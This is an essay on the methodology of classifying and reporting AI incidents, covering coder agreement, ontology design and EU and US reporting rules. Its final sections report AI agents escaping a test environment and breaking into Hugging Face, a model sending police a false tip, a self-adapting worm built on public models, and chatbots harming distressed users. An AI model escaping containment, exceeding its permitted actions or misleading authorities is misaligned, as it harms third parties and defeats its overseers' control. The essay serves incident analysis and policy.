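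The coding rules can produce odd results even when two coders agree perfectly. Another rule puts a faked political video under disinformation if a campaign or a named political group produced or spread it, and under false or misleading information if nobody has identified who was behind it. Allmendinger and colleagues count everything in the second category as a system failure, although the video generator may have done exactly what its user wanted.

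The MIT AI Risk Initiative also uses a language model to label incidents for its tracker. It reports that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is forthcoming. This result is hard to judge without the figures, because the two experts may often disagree. An expert is also likely to agree more with a consensus than with one other expert, because a consensus leaves out some individual mistakes. A model that agrees with the consensus only as well as two experts agree with each other may therefore be less reliable than either of them. The initiative advises users to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to check them by other means.

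CSET repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and procedures for its AI Harm Taxonomy, partly so that different people would apply it in the same way. Paeth and colleagues conclude that such work can reduce the variation between annotators but not remove it, in part because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task. Intangible harms are especially difficult to label because it is often unclear whether the harm occurred or was only possible. The GMF taxonomy deals with some of this uncertainty by having annotators save the relevant passage, explain their reasoning and mark each label as known or potential. A language model may well apply one reading of "harm" more consistently than a group of people would, but people may still disagree with that reading.

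### Does a formal ontology improve agreement?

If vague definitions cause some of the disagreement, logical definitions might reduce it. Studies of SNOMED CT, a terminology for patient records, offer a partial test because many of its terms have logical definitions.

Early results on agreement between coders were poor. In a 2007 experiment by Andrews, Richesson and Krischer, three professional coding companies assigned SNOMED CT terms to questions from medical research forms. According to *CUILESS2016*, a paper about a coded collection of clinical text, all three agreed on only 33% of the core terms, and the two that agreed most often did so on 44%.

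*Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues, 2018) examined why coders disagree. Two annotators with medical training coded 20 short extracts from patient records, and two experts prepared a reference version. The annotators agreed on 67 of the 231 phrases in the extracts (29%). The reference version differed from their shared coding on 17 of those 67.

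Most of the disagreements came from human error, such as carelessness or gaps in medical knowledge. For example, "MVT", which stood for three cancer drugs, was coded as "multivitamin agent". But SNOMED CT's structure was a factor in 22 cases. SNOMED CT has one term for malignant lymphoma as a disease and another for the abnormality in the tissue, so coders have to choose between them. An ontology of AI incidents that separated a harmful event from the resulting injury, as BFO encourages, could cause the same kind of disagreement.

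Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues found no disagreement between annotators that reasoning over SNOMED CT's logical definitions could resolve. For "former smoker", for example, one annotator chose "ex-smoker" and the other combined "smoker" with "in the past". A reasoner couldn't recognise these as equivalent because SNOMED CT didn't define "ex-smoker" as that combination. This wasn't a full test of the logic, though, because the annotators' instructions left out SNOMED CT's rules for combining terms.

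A more recent study, *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), had better results. Two rheumatologists coded the same 291 entries from lists of diagnoses in hospital letters and chose exactly the same terms 73% of the time. They did so for 82% of entries with a single diagnosis but only 8% of entries with several. This difference is relevant to AI incidents, which often involve more than one harm.

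Del-Pinto and colleagues also used SNOMED CT's hierarchy to measure how far apart the answers were, and 95% were within three steps of each other. If one coder chooses "shoulder tendinitis" and another chooses a broader term for disorders of the shoulder tendons, the hierarchy lets a search for the broader term find both records. But the number of steps can be misleading. A panel of doctors rejected "disorder of colon" as a code for mild colitis, although it was only one step from the right answer.

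The two rheumatologists matched the panel's agreed answers 78% of the time on average, slightly more often than they matched each other. Their membership of the panel probably raised that figure, but a difference in this direction makes the MIT initiative's comparison hard to interpret.

Coders can reach high agreement without logical definitions. In *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) had two trained coders convert MedDRA's preferred terms for adverse events to the next broader level, and the coders' agreement (kappa) was 0.85. This was a much easier task because VAERS staff had already coded the reports and MedDRA's hierarchy links the two levels.

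Practical details, such as which search program coders use, may matter as much as logic. Miñarro-Giménez and colleagues cite a study by Chiang and others in which three doctors all chose the same SNOMED CT term 44% of the time with one search program and 53% with another. None of these studies shows how the same people would have done with a plain list of the same terms, so they can't settle whether logical definitions help. They do show that coders can disagree even when an ontology has many such definitions. SNOMED CT's size probably adds to the disagreement. Del-Pinto and colleagues' coders had more than 107,000 clinical findings to choose from, while someone using the MIT taxonomy has 24 subdomains.

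### What remains for an ontology if models can code anything

When coding was slow, people who wanted comparable data had a strong reason to agree on categories in advance. Allmendinger and colleagues, however, used a model to label all 9,001 incidents, covering harms, companies, and each system's purpose, degree of autonomy and sector of use. They published their codebook as a set of prompts, so anyone can run it with another model or change the categories and relabel the incidents. That makes it easier to recode records instead of mapping them, as Mylius suggested.

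A codebook in English can also contain priorities and defaults, which OWL can't express. The rules for difficult risk types apply in a fixed order, so an earlier rule takes priority over a later one. If the sources don't show when a harm began, the incident takes the date of its database record by default.

Recoding requires the original sources, which the AIID stores in full but a regulator may not share. Results can also shift because AI companies regularly replace their models. If a new model applies "deployer" slightly differently, a company's incident count could rise without any new incidents. Recoding the old incidents with the new model would make the years comparable again, but the results would no longer match figures already published.

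It is also hard to check how a model chose between two categories. A quotation shows which passage it used, but not why it assigned one label rather than another. A reasoner, by contrast, derives its conclusions from axioms that anyone can inspect, and always gives the same result for the same data. But this only helps after the labels have been assigned, and the conclusions can be no more reliable than those labels.

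Fixed definitions can still be useful at that later stage. Allmendinger and colleagues worked out some of their categories from the labels without asking a model. One of these, representational harm, covers discrimination and toxic content that affect a group or society, unless the harm is economic. In OWL it could be a defined class:

```
RepresentationalHarmIncident EquivalentTo (Incident
    and (riskType some (Discrimination or ToxicContent))
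    and (harmedParty some (GroupOfPersons or Society))
    and not (harmType some EconomicHarm))
```

The definition is clear, but under the open-world assumption a reasoner would leave each incident out of the class until someone stated that it involved no economic harm. A short program can treat a missing economic label as a "no", which is reasonable here because the model had instructions to record every type of harm that the sources show. So even for this job, a published definition and ordinary code may work better than OWL.

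Fixed rules can also catch some of a model's mistakes. For example, a SHACL shape could flag any incident that a model has labelled as both causing a death and harming nobody, but it would miss a wrong label that is consistent with all the others.

For public incidents whose sources survive, recoding is probably a better way to compare taxonomies than mapping them to each other through an ontology. The case for an ontology is stronger when the sources are confidential, or when people need figures that stay comparable for many years. A database that relies on models could partly protect its figures by keeping a few hundred hand-coded incidents and testing each new model on them. If kappa for deployers fell from 0.85 to 0.65, the editors would know not to read much into a sudden change in which companies had the most incidents.

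## AI harms that resist fixed classes

Careful coding produces useful labels only if the categories fit the events. They fit the Robbinsville accident fairly well, because it happened on one day, in one building, and hospitals could count the victims. Many AI harms have no clear date, victim or cause, and people disagree about whether some of them are harms at all. Paeth and colleagues found that the AIID's hardest incidents often combine several of these problems. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involves most of them.

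### No clear start or end

The Dutch government introduced a childcare benefit in 2005. It pays parents in advance and calculates later how much they should have received, so families sometimes have to repay part of it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) traces how the tax authorities came to treat ordinary mistakes as fraud. They adopted harsher and more automated enforcement from 2011. In 2013 they added a risk classification model, a self-learning algorithm that scored applications and gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality. When an application scored high, the authorities suspended payments and an official investigated. They could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature. The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the cabinet in January 2021.

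It still hasn't clearly ended. In November 2026, a court in The Hague ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards one mother's children (van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). The authorities had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight years, and she had lost her home twice. The court has yet to decide how much non-material harm the children suffered, which is difficult partly because other problems in the family may have contributed.

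The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* gives the whole affair a single date, 1 September 2018, which is probably about when the scandal came to light. A chart of incidents by year would therefore show a harm that had been going on for at least five years as a 2018 incident. One of the six news reports attached to the record opens with a woman who received her repayment demand in 2012, before the tax authorities had the risk model. Two others are about a separate welfare algorithm in Rotterdam.

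Paeth and colleagues describe a tension between recording one incident for the whole scandal and recording one for each family. BFO allows both, with each family's case as a part of the larger one. Dates can also be ranges. For an imaginary family, the data might look like this:

```
N:scandal   type            AIIncident
N:scandal   hasPart         N:family1
N:family1   type            AIIncident
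N:family1   earliestStart   2013-01-01
N:family1   latestStart     2013-12-31
N:family1   earliestEnd     2018-01-01
N:family1   latestEnd       2021-01-15
```

An analyst who wants to know which incidents were under way in a given year can then apply two tests:

- An incident was certainly under way if its latest possible start is no later than 31 December of that year and its earliest possible end is no earlier than 1 January.
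- It was possibly under way if its earliest possible start is no later than 31 December and its latest possible end is no earlier than 1 January.

This family's incident was certainly under way in 2015 and possibly under way in 2020. Testing every record for both certainty and possibility gives a lower and an upper figure for each year, showing uncertainty that a single date for everybody would hide.

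A query for AI incidents would return both the scandal and every family's case, so the analyst still has to choose whether to count one Dutch incident or tens of thousands. It is also unclear which families to include. The reports attached to the AIID record mention 26,000 families and more than 20,000 parents, but 44,000 people eventually received compensation. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC found that at least 20,000 of them were not victims. Officials had accepted these parents on the grounds that the tax authorities had stopped their benefits without a warning letter, but records showed that the authorities had sent many of them one. The finance ministry replied that nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file.

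Even a complete reassessment might not show how many of these were AI incidents, because some families would probably have lost their benefits without any algorithm. Amnesty International calls the risk model a "small but important" part of a scandal that also involved rigid laws, ruthless debt collection and officials who ignored warnings.

Disinformation campaigns have similar boundary problems, and they also change over time. AIID editors have a separate record for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because that video received enough coverage. Paeth and colleagues explain that journalists covering other campaigns often merge many events into one story and leave out the details editors would need to separate them.

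### One failure repeated many times

If a chatbot responds badly to one person in distress, it will probably respond badly to others, so counting incident entries can understate the number of harmful conversations. The 12 AIID entries that Mengesha and colleagues found for 2025 represent between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. Six entries described individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three described safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers, and three summarised a wider problem.

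Two of those summaries account for nearly the whole range. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other harms. The first is a doubtful basis for counting harm because the chatbot may have responded well to some of those users.

The OECD's monitor, AIM, had the opposite problem. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching records for the United States in 2025, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and summaries.

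They also made a rough estimate that didn't depend on incident reports. OpenAI had published the share of its weekly users whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%) and figures on how often its models responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues applied these to the estimated number of people in the US using any chatbot. The results differ enormously from the counts of records:

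| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Harmful conversations those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times as many |
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times as many |
| Separate cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations in the US | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
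| Estimated share of relevant conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The last row suggests chatbots became safer per conversation, while every row above it suggests things got worse. The estimates assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, and Mengesha and colleagues give only 59% weight to the conclusion that harm per conversation fell as use grew. Counting entries could not have supported even that tentative conclusion.

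In OWL, an instance is one thing, whether it represents one conversation or 100,000. A project can reduce the confusion by giving summaries a class of their own, with a lowest and highest number of cases:

```
H:summary1   type           IncidentGroup
H:summary1   minimumCount   10000
H:summary1   maximumCount   100000
```

Variant identifiers can cover repeated incidents that someone can tell apart. OWL has no addition, but a SPARQL query or another program can easily add the counts. Knowing whether two groups overlap is much harder. A death with its own record may also be included in a company's total, and checking would require the company to reveal whose conversations it had counted.

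### Harm to society with no identifiable victim

In AIID's Incident 348, YouTube's algorithm allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 US presidential election than to people who didn't. Paeth and colleagues consider it unclear whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm. They see a danger to society if one counts polarised political discussion as a harm in itself.

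An ontology can easily go wrong here. Most incidents have a victim, so its developers might write:

```
Harm SubClassOf (harmTo some Person)
```

If an editor then records that the recommendations resulted in a harm, the reasoner infers that at least one person was harmed. No source identifies such a person, and there may not be one. Without the axiom, though, a reasoner can't infer from a record of a broken wrist that someone was hurt.

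The better option is to let the harmed party be a person, a group or society, as Allmendinger and colleagues do in their codebook. An ontology can record the evidence as a comparison between two groups of viewers, much as the vaccine ontology has a class for vaccinated populations. The comparison shows that the two groups saw different things, but whether that difference harmed society is a separate judgement, which an axiom can state but not support. Naming society as the victim also adds little information, because every incident of this kind has the same victim and readers cannot use the field to tell minor cases from serious ones.

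The field for harmed parties is a problem even in the AIID's record of the Dutch scandal, which had thousands of identifiable victims. The record lists Dutch families and the Dutch Tax Authority as harmed parties, and also lists the tax authority as the organisation that deployed the system. An editor may have been thinking of damage to the authority's reputation, but the record doesn't distinguish that from the harm to the families.

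Some harms to society never become incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its tracker's severity scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as labour displacement. If a thousand companies each replace three employees with software, 3,000 people lose their jobs, but there may be no single event for an editor to record. News-based databases miss even more harms because they favour sudden, dramatic events and reports in English.

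For harms that are very common, very diffuse or too private for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the AI systems. An ontology could link a survey of job losses to related incidents, but only the survey would measure the losses.

### Uncertain facts and causes

Outsiders rarely know exactly why an AI system failed, so the GMF taxonomy has "known" and "potential" labels. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, define "known" as near-certain and "potential" as having an "above-average" degree of certainty.

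Annotators start with the system's goal, which is the easiest thing to establish. For AIID's Incident 72, the news reports are enough to show that the goal was translation. Annotators then use other incidents with the same goal, and expert knowledge of how such systems work, to infer the likely methods. From the methods they infer the likely causes of failure. In the first 41 incidents, about 49% of the labels were known and 51% potential. Each incident had on average 1.2 goals and 3.8 failure causes.

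This is a sensible way to work with limited evidence, but the labels are not independent. Suppose annotators mark biased training data as a potential cause of a translation failure partly because earlier translation incidents have that label. If a researcher later finds that biased data is the most common cause of translation failures, the finding will partly reflect the annotators' guesses.

There are several ways to carry the GMF labels over into OWL. The most obvious is to state the cause as a fact and attach "potential" to the statement as an annotation, which is OWL's version of a comment. This is a trap, because reasoners ignore annotations and would treat the cause as established. It is safer to make each label a thing in its own right. Here an annotator has given a fictional incident, `A:21`, a potential cause:

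```
L:1   type         Classification
L:1   classifies   A:21
L:1   assigns      GMF:DistributionalBias
L:1   confidence   "potential"
L:1   basedOn      L:passage1
L:1   assignedBy   L:annotator1
```

These triples record only that somebody made this judgement. A short program can copy the known labels into the main data as ordinary facts and put the potential ones in a separate named graph. An analyst can then run each query without and with that graph. If 30 incidents have biased data as a known cause and another 50 have it as a potential cause, the analyst can report both 30 and 80. The true number could be higher than 80, because under the open-world assumption an incident without the label may have the same cause.

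The two labels are too coarse for much more than this. Suppose an incident has three potential causes, each with an independent 60% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. A reasoner that loads the graph of potential causes treats all three as true and draws any conclusion that follows from them together. Someone could replace the labels with percentages and do the calculation outside OWL, but annotators who are guessing from news stories probably can't tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance.

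Some facts are also impossible to establish. Paeth and colleagues point out that logs may be incomplete or destroyed, so even a legal duty to report incidents would leave gaps. They add that causation depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. In the Dutch case, Amnesty International found that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications had no access to the information behind a score. They therefore could not have recorded why the model had selected a family.

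### Contested and intangible harms

By 2022 the AIID had received at least nine reports about face recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had not accepted them as an incident because they were waiting for a known case in which the system misidentified someone. McGregor and colleagues describe another view, in which there is an incident even if the system never makes a mistake, because its existence already affects Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But they also note that the people who staff the checkpoints might impose the same harms without the software, in which case the AI system would fail the AIID's test for being implicated.

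Two people could agree on everything the cameras do and still disagree about whether using them is a harm. Paeth and colleagues say that intangible harms often depend on social norms or cultural context. In AIID incident 415, Facebook produced an offensive translation for the Thai king's birthday ceremony. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so an editor there might rate the incident as serious, while an editor in a country where people routinely mock their head of state might see an embarrassing software error.

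An ontology can have one shared class of incidents, or it can record who classified each event and how. Suppose that AIID editors class the checkpoint system as an issue and a human rights group classes it as an incident:

| | One shared class | Attributed classifications |
|---|---|---|
| What the data state | The system is an incident, or it isn't | The editors call it an issue and the rights group calls it an incident |
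| Totals | One for everybody | One for each organisation |
| Disagreements | Editors settle them before entering the data | A query can list them |
| Main drawback | People who reject the definition may stop contributing | Users have to choose whose classification to trust |

Recording who made each classification seems better for contested harms. Each organisation's labels can go in its own named graph, as with the disputed claims about the warehouse machine, so the two views don't contradict each other unless someone loads both. The list of disagreements also helps show whether the organisations' data can be compared or combined. Most comparisons will probably hold if they disagree about 5% of incidents, but a combined total would mean very little if they disagree about half.

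Replacing a contested label with a fact that both sides accept also helps. People who disagree about whether the Dutch authorities violated children's rights can still agree that a court in The Hague ruled against the state in November 2026. An editor in any country can record the ruling without endorsing it. But such facts cover only a few cases. Van Arendonk reports that the judgment doesn't automatically apply to other children, and most intangible harms never reach a court.

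Neither method helps a regulator who has to publish one figure. If a company can record classifications under its own name, it can classify all its own incidents as harmless. Someone then has to decide that this classification doesn't count, which requires the same argument about norms that attributing the labels was supposed to avoid.

### Harm without malfunction

AIID's Incident 544 covers deepfakes and other AI-generated disinformation in Turkey's 2023 presidential election, where the software probably did what its users wanted. An ontology whose developers had mainly driverless cars in mind might contain this axiom:

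```
AIIncident SubClassOf (hasPart some TechnicalFailure)
```

The reasoner would infer that something had gone wrong inside the video generator. A hierarchy that first divides incidents by type of failure has the same bias, though less visibly, because editors would have to file the deepfake under a failure that didn't happen or under "other".

The remedy is to drop the axiom and make the origin of the harm a separate facet, with values for malfunction, misuse and normal operation. Normal operation needs its own value because a system can cause harm without an attacker or a fault. YouTube's recommendations may well be an example, if the algorithm was designed to find videos that people would watch.

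These values can still be hard to apply. Suppose two companies' video generators both produce the same fake speech by a politician, but only one company had promised to block such requests. That company's safeguard malfunctioned, while the other company's system operated normally. The less careful company then has fewer recorded malfunctions. A project could avoid this by defining malfunction against a common standard for what video generators should refuse, but people would first have to agree on the standard.

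Misuse is also difficult to count. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to deepfake scams but couldn't classify the trend, because attackers don't declare what they do and failed attempts go unreported. The most successful deepfakes may also be missing from the databases. If nobody realises that a video is fake, no journalist writes about it and no editor records it.

### New categories and old trends

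New kinds of harm eventually force people to change their categories, as when the MIT tracker added epistemic harm. Pittaras and McGregor expected such changes when they developed GMF. They didn't fix a list of goals, methods or failures in advance, so that the tags could develop along with expert opinion.

Changes of this kind can alter an incident's description even if nobody learns anything new about the incident. An older copy of the AIID's page on the Dutch scandal shows one machine-assigned risk subdomain, unfair discrimination, from a list of 23. A newer copy in Japanese, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 101*, uses a list of 24. It keeps unfair discrimination as the main subdomain and adds loss of human agency and lack of robustness. Both copies have the same six reports, but a count of incidents that involve a lack of robustness would now include one more.

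The newer page also shows which version of the prompt was used for the classification, that this is the second revision, and that no person has corrected it. This is good practice because researchers can at least see that a change in the labels may have come from a change in the software.

In OWL, each release of an ontology can have its own IRI, and a record can state which release its labels came from. If the meaning of a class changes, the ontology's developers can create a new class with a new IRI and mark the old one as deprecated, so that records using the old class keep their original meaning.

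How much a change disturbs the older labels depends on what kind of change it is:

- **Adding a narrower class** does little damage. If developers add "burn" under "injury", every incident that editors have labelled as an injury is still an injury.
- **Adding a class beside an existing one** can create a false trend. If coders may choose only one category and a new one takes over some of the cases, the old category shrinks although the harm hasn't become rarer.
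- **Changing a definition but keeping the name** is the hardest to notice. If a database starts to count near misses as incidents, its total rises and nothing in the column heading explains why.

A database can correct for some of this by coding the same incidents under both versions. Suppose editors recode a sample of 200 incidents from 2025 and find that 40 involve false information under the old version and 50 under the new one, a ratio of 1.25. If the full 2025 count under the old version was 400, the comparable figure under the new version is about 400 × 1.25 = 500. A 2026 count of 520 under the new version is then a rise of about 4%. Comparing 520 directly with 400 would give a rise of 30%.

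The ratio is only as reliable as the sample, and it may drift if the mix of incidents changes. It also can't be used for an entirely new category, because the old count is zero. A chart of epistemic harm that starts in the year the category appeared would show an apparent surge. Earlier years should be marked "not assessed" or recoded from the original sources.

Recoding old articles, even with better software, can't recover harms the articles left out. Journalists write about the harms that concern people at the time. A 2016 article about a faulty algorithm may not mention the victims' mental health because the reporter didn't ask about it. A coder who applies today's categories to that article will find no psychological harm, so a chart of psychological harm over time will still rise after recoding.

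### Which of these problems come from OWL

Some of the difficulties come from OWL and would disappear if the same records were in a spreadsheet, with a codebook in English instead of axioms. A spreadsheet can add up numbers of victims, multiply probabilities and hold two conflicting labels in one row without affecting any other row. OWL can't do this arithmetic, but SPARQL or a short program can. Conflicting labels can also make merged OWL data contradictory, unless named graphs keep them apart.

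The unnamed victim of YouTube's recommendations and the imaginary fault in the video generator both come from requiring something that not every incident has, rather than from OWL itself. A spreadsheet with a compulsory column for the person harmed would also push an editor to type something when there was no such person, and the entry would look the same as a real one.

The remaining difficulties would be just as bad in the spreadsheet. It would also lack a start date for the Dutch scandal, a count of the private conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, and an agreed view of face recognition at checkpoints. People will change the categories of any classification they use for long enough, and the changes will disturb its trends. Date ranges, attributed labels and version numbers make these problems easier to see, and can be recorded without OWL.

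OWL has an advantage when a reasoner can compare two precise definitions, as with the AIID's and the OECD's treatment of near misses. But this works only for conditions that someone can write as axioms and check against the records. "Violates the right to privacy" doesn't meet that requirement, although it is among the categories people most need to compare.

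## Reporting rules, plain schemas and the cost of upkeep

Governments that want reports of AI incidents can't wait until everyone agrees on what violates a right to privacy. It is simpler to give everyone who reports an incident the same form. The OECD proposed such a form in 2025, and it is probably the main alternative to a formal ontology.

### How 88 criteria became 29

Perset and colleagues started from four sources: the AIID, the OECD's AIM, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems, and an OECD website about product recalls. In these they found 88 criteria, or possible fields, for describing an incident, an AI system or a faulty product. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources, such as the country and the affected groups. They then added 19 less common criteria that they considered important, such as details about the person submitting the report.

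Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- supporting material, such as links or documents;
- information about the submitter;
- how the AI system was related to the incident;
- severity;
- type of harm.

The date, the country, the system's name and the organisations behind it are all optional, although a report's description would probably mention some of them. Another optional field covers the amount of harm, with choices such as deaths, injuries and economic losses. Perset and colleagues give its format as multiple choice, so it isn't clear where the number goes. A regulator who wants to count injuries by year would need stricter rules for these fields, and the framework allows organisations to make more of them mandatory.

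Some fields take free text and others have a fixed list of choices, which software can count more easily. Thirteen of the 29 fields include the choice "other (specify)", which lets people report things the OECD didn't foresee, but people may use it inconsistently. The list of harm types has no entry for a security breach, for example, so one submitter might choose "economic/property" and another "other". Adding an entry for breaches later would make it harder to compare counts over time, as new categories usually do.

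The form also lets people choose several severity levels, so one report could be both a "hazard" and an "incident". An ontology could prevent this by making the two classes disjoint, but a form that accepts only one answer could prevent it too.

The framework is good at providing common fields but does much less for identifiers. None of the 29 fields is for an incident number, and the names of companies and systems are free text, so software would treat "OpenAI" and "Open AI" as two companies. The fields are defined mostly by short explanations in English. The main exception is the industry field, which uses an existing international classification. Perset and colleagues accept that countries will apply the form differently, and suggest that studying the differences will show how people in different places perceive incidents. That may well be true, but the differences also make it risky to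 add up countries' totals.

### What companies have to report

The OECD's form is voluntary, but some laws now require reports. The EU's AI Act has two separate duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as some that screen job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Both use the term "serious incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the legal definition, under which an incident or malfunction has to lead, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these:

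- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

In the United States, the main duties come from state laws. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes California's SB 53, which is already in force, and similar laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. The table combines this account with the Commission's draft guidance and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary of the Article 55 template by the law firm act legal.

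| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
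| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the text. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. Those rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, and companies probably won't have to file many of these reports until then.

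The European Commission released its draft guidance together with a template for Article 73 reports, and said it wanted both to align with the OECD's framework (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the guidance as a draft on a page that includes the new dates.

Reports and incidents are easy to confuse under the Article 55 template. According to act legal, companies have to update an initial report every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. They may also group several similar incidents in one report. The template lacks a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which the law firm would have expected. Without one, a regulator's software could count three reports about the same incident as three incidents. It could also count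 several incidents grouped in one report as a single incident.

The state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, cover far fewer companies. Mengesha and colleagues describe them as applying to only a handful of developers, and only to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. The RAISE Act identifies frontier models by how much money and computing power went into training them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that a regulator can learn little from this about the risk from AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who used publicly available models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang would rather judge risk by how much freedom a system has, where people use it and which tools it can control.

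No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such events, but a federal process began in October 2026. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design a disclosure process. Hoefer also reports that three federal agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

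The federal practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The agencies also define a near miss and want developers to share information about both.

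One of Hoefer's examples is a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Of these three dates, the OECD's form has a field only for the date the tip was sent. EU deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, so an authority using the form would need to add a field for that date to check whether companies had reported on time.

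### One break-in under several rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities, while California officials said the event didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

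It is unclear whether EU law required the notification. Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response.

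A database with a single box for "reportable incident" can't represent this properly. It is better to describe the event once and attach each legal judgement separately, as with the disputed labels in the last section:

```
E:breakin   type           Process
E:breakin   carriedOutBy   E:agents
E:breakin   affected       E:HuggingFace

E:notice    type           Notification
E:notice    isAbout        E:breakin
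E:notice    sentBy         E:OpenAI
E:notice    sentTo         E:AIOffice

L:2         type           Classification
L:2         classifies     E:breakin
L:2         underRule      CA:SB53
L:2         assigns        CA:BelowThreshold
L:2         assignedBy     E:CaliforniaOfficials

L:3         type           Classification
L:3         classifies     E:breakin
L:3         underRule      US:FederalPractices
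L:3         assigns        US:ControlIncident
L:3         assignedBy     E:analyst1
```

The notice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is a separate event. OpenAI may have sent it as a precaution, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI considered the break-in a serious incident. `L:3` is an imaginary analyst's judgement. The break-in seems to fit the federal definition, but the agencies published that definition three months later.

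A query could list every event that a company reported to one authority but that another considered too minor. When New York's law takes effect, officials there can add their own judgements about new events without changing how anyone describes the events. A spreadsheet with one table for events and another for judgements could do the same.

### Why legal thresholds make poor classes

It would be more useful still if a reasoner could apply the thresholds itself. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 shows why this is difficult, even where it gives a number. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price before it counts as serious. This looks like an easy axiom:

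```
SeriousPropertyHarm SubClassOf (damagePercent some decimal[> 5])
```

But the European Commission also requires the damage to leave the property unfit for its purpose, and says officials should consider the property's cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods. The axiom therefore can't be an equivalence, so a reasoner can't use it to find serious cases. At best, it could help catch a report that labels damage of 3% as serious, which a SHACL check could also do.

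Other thresholds have no number. The Act's definition covers any breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the Commission wants reports only of breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. A project that wrote an axiom requiring at least 1,000 victims would be making up a legal rule.

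Similar terms can also have different definitions. The OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident" is very close to the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", but the OECD requires a violation of rights to be *serious* and the Act does not. The Commission's narrow reading of the Act brings the two definitions closer together. If a court rejected that reading, the difference would widen again without a change to either text. A mapping between them should use `closeMatch`, and somebody should check it after every important ruling.

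The meaning of "incident" varies within EU law. The rules on medical devices treat a malfunction as one kind of incident. The AI Act's phrase "incident or malfunctioning" implies that the two are separate, but the Commission advises against treating this as a strict distinction. An ontology developer who read only the Act might make the two classes disjoint. Events recorded as both, which officials consider normal, would then produce contradictions.

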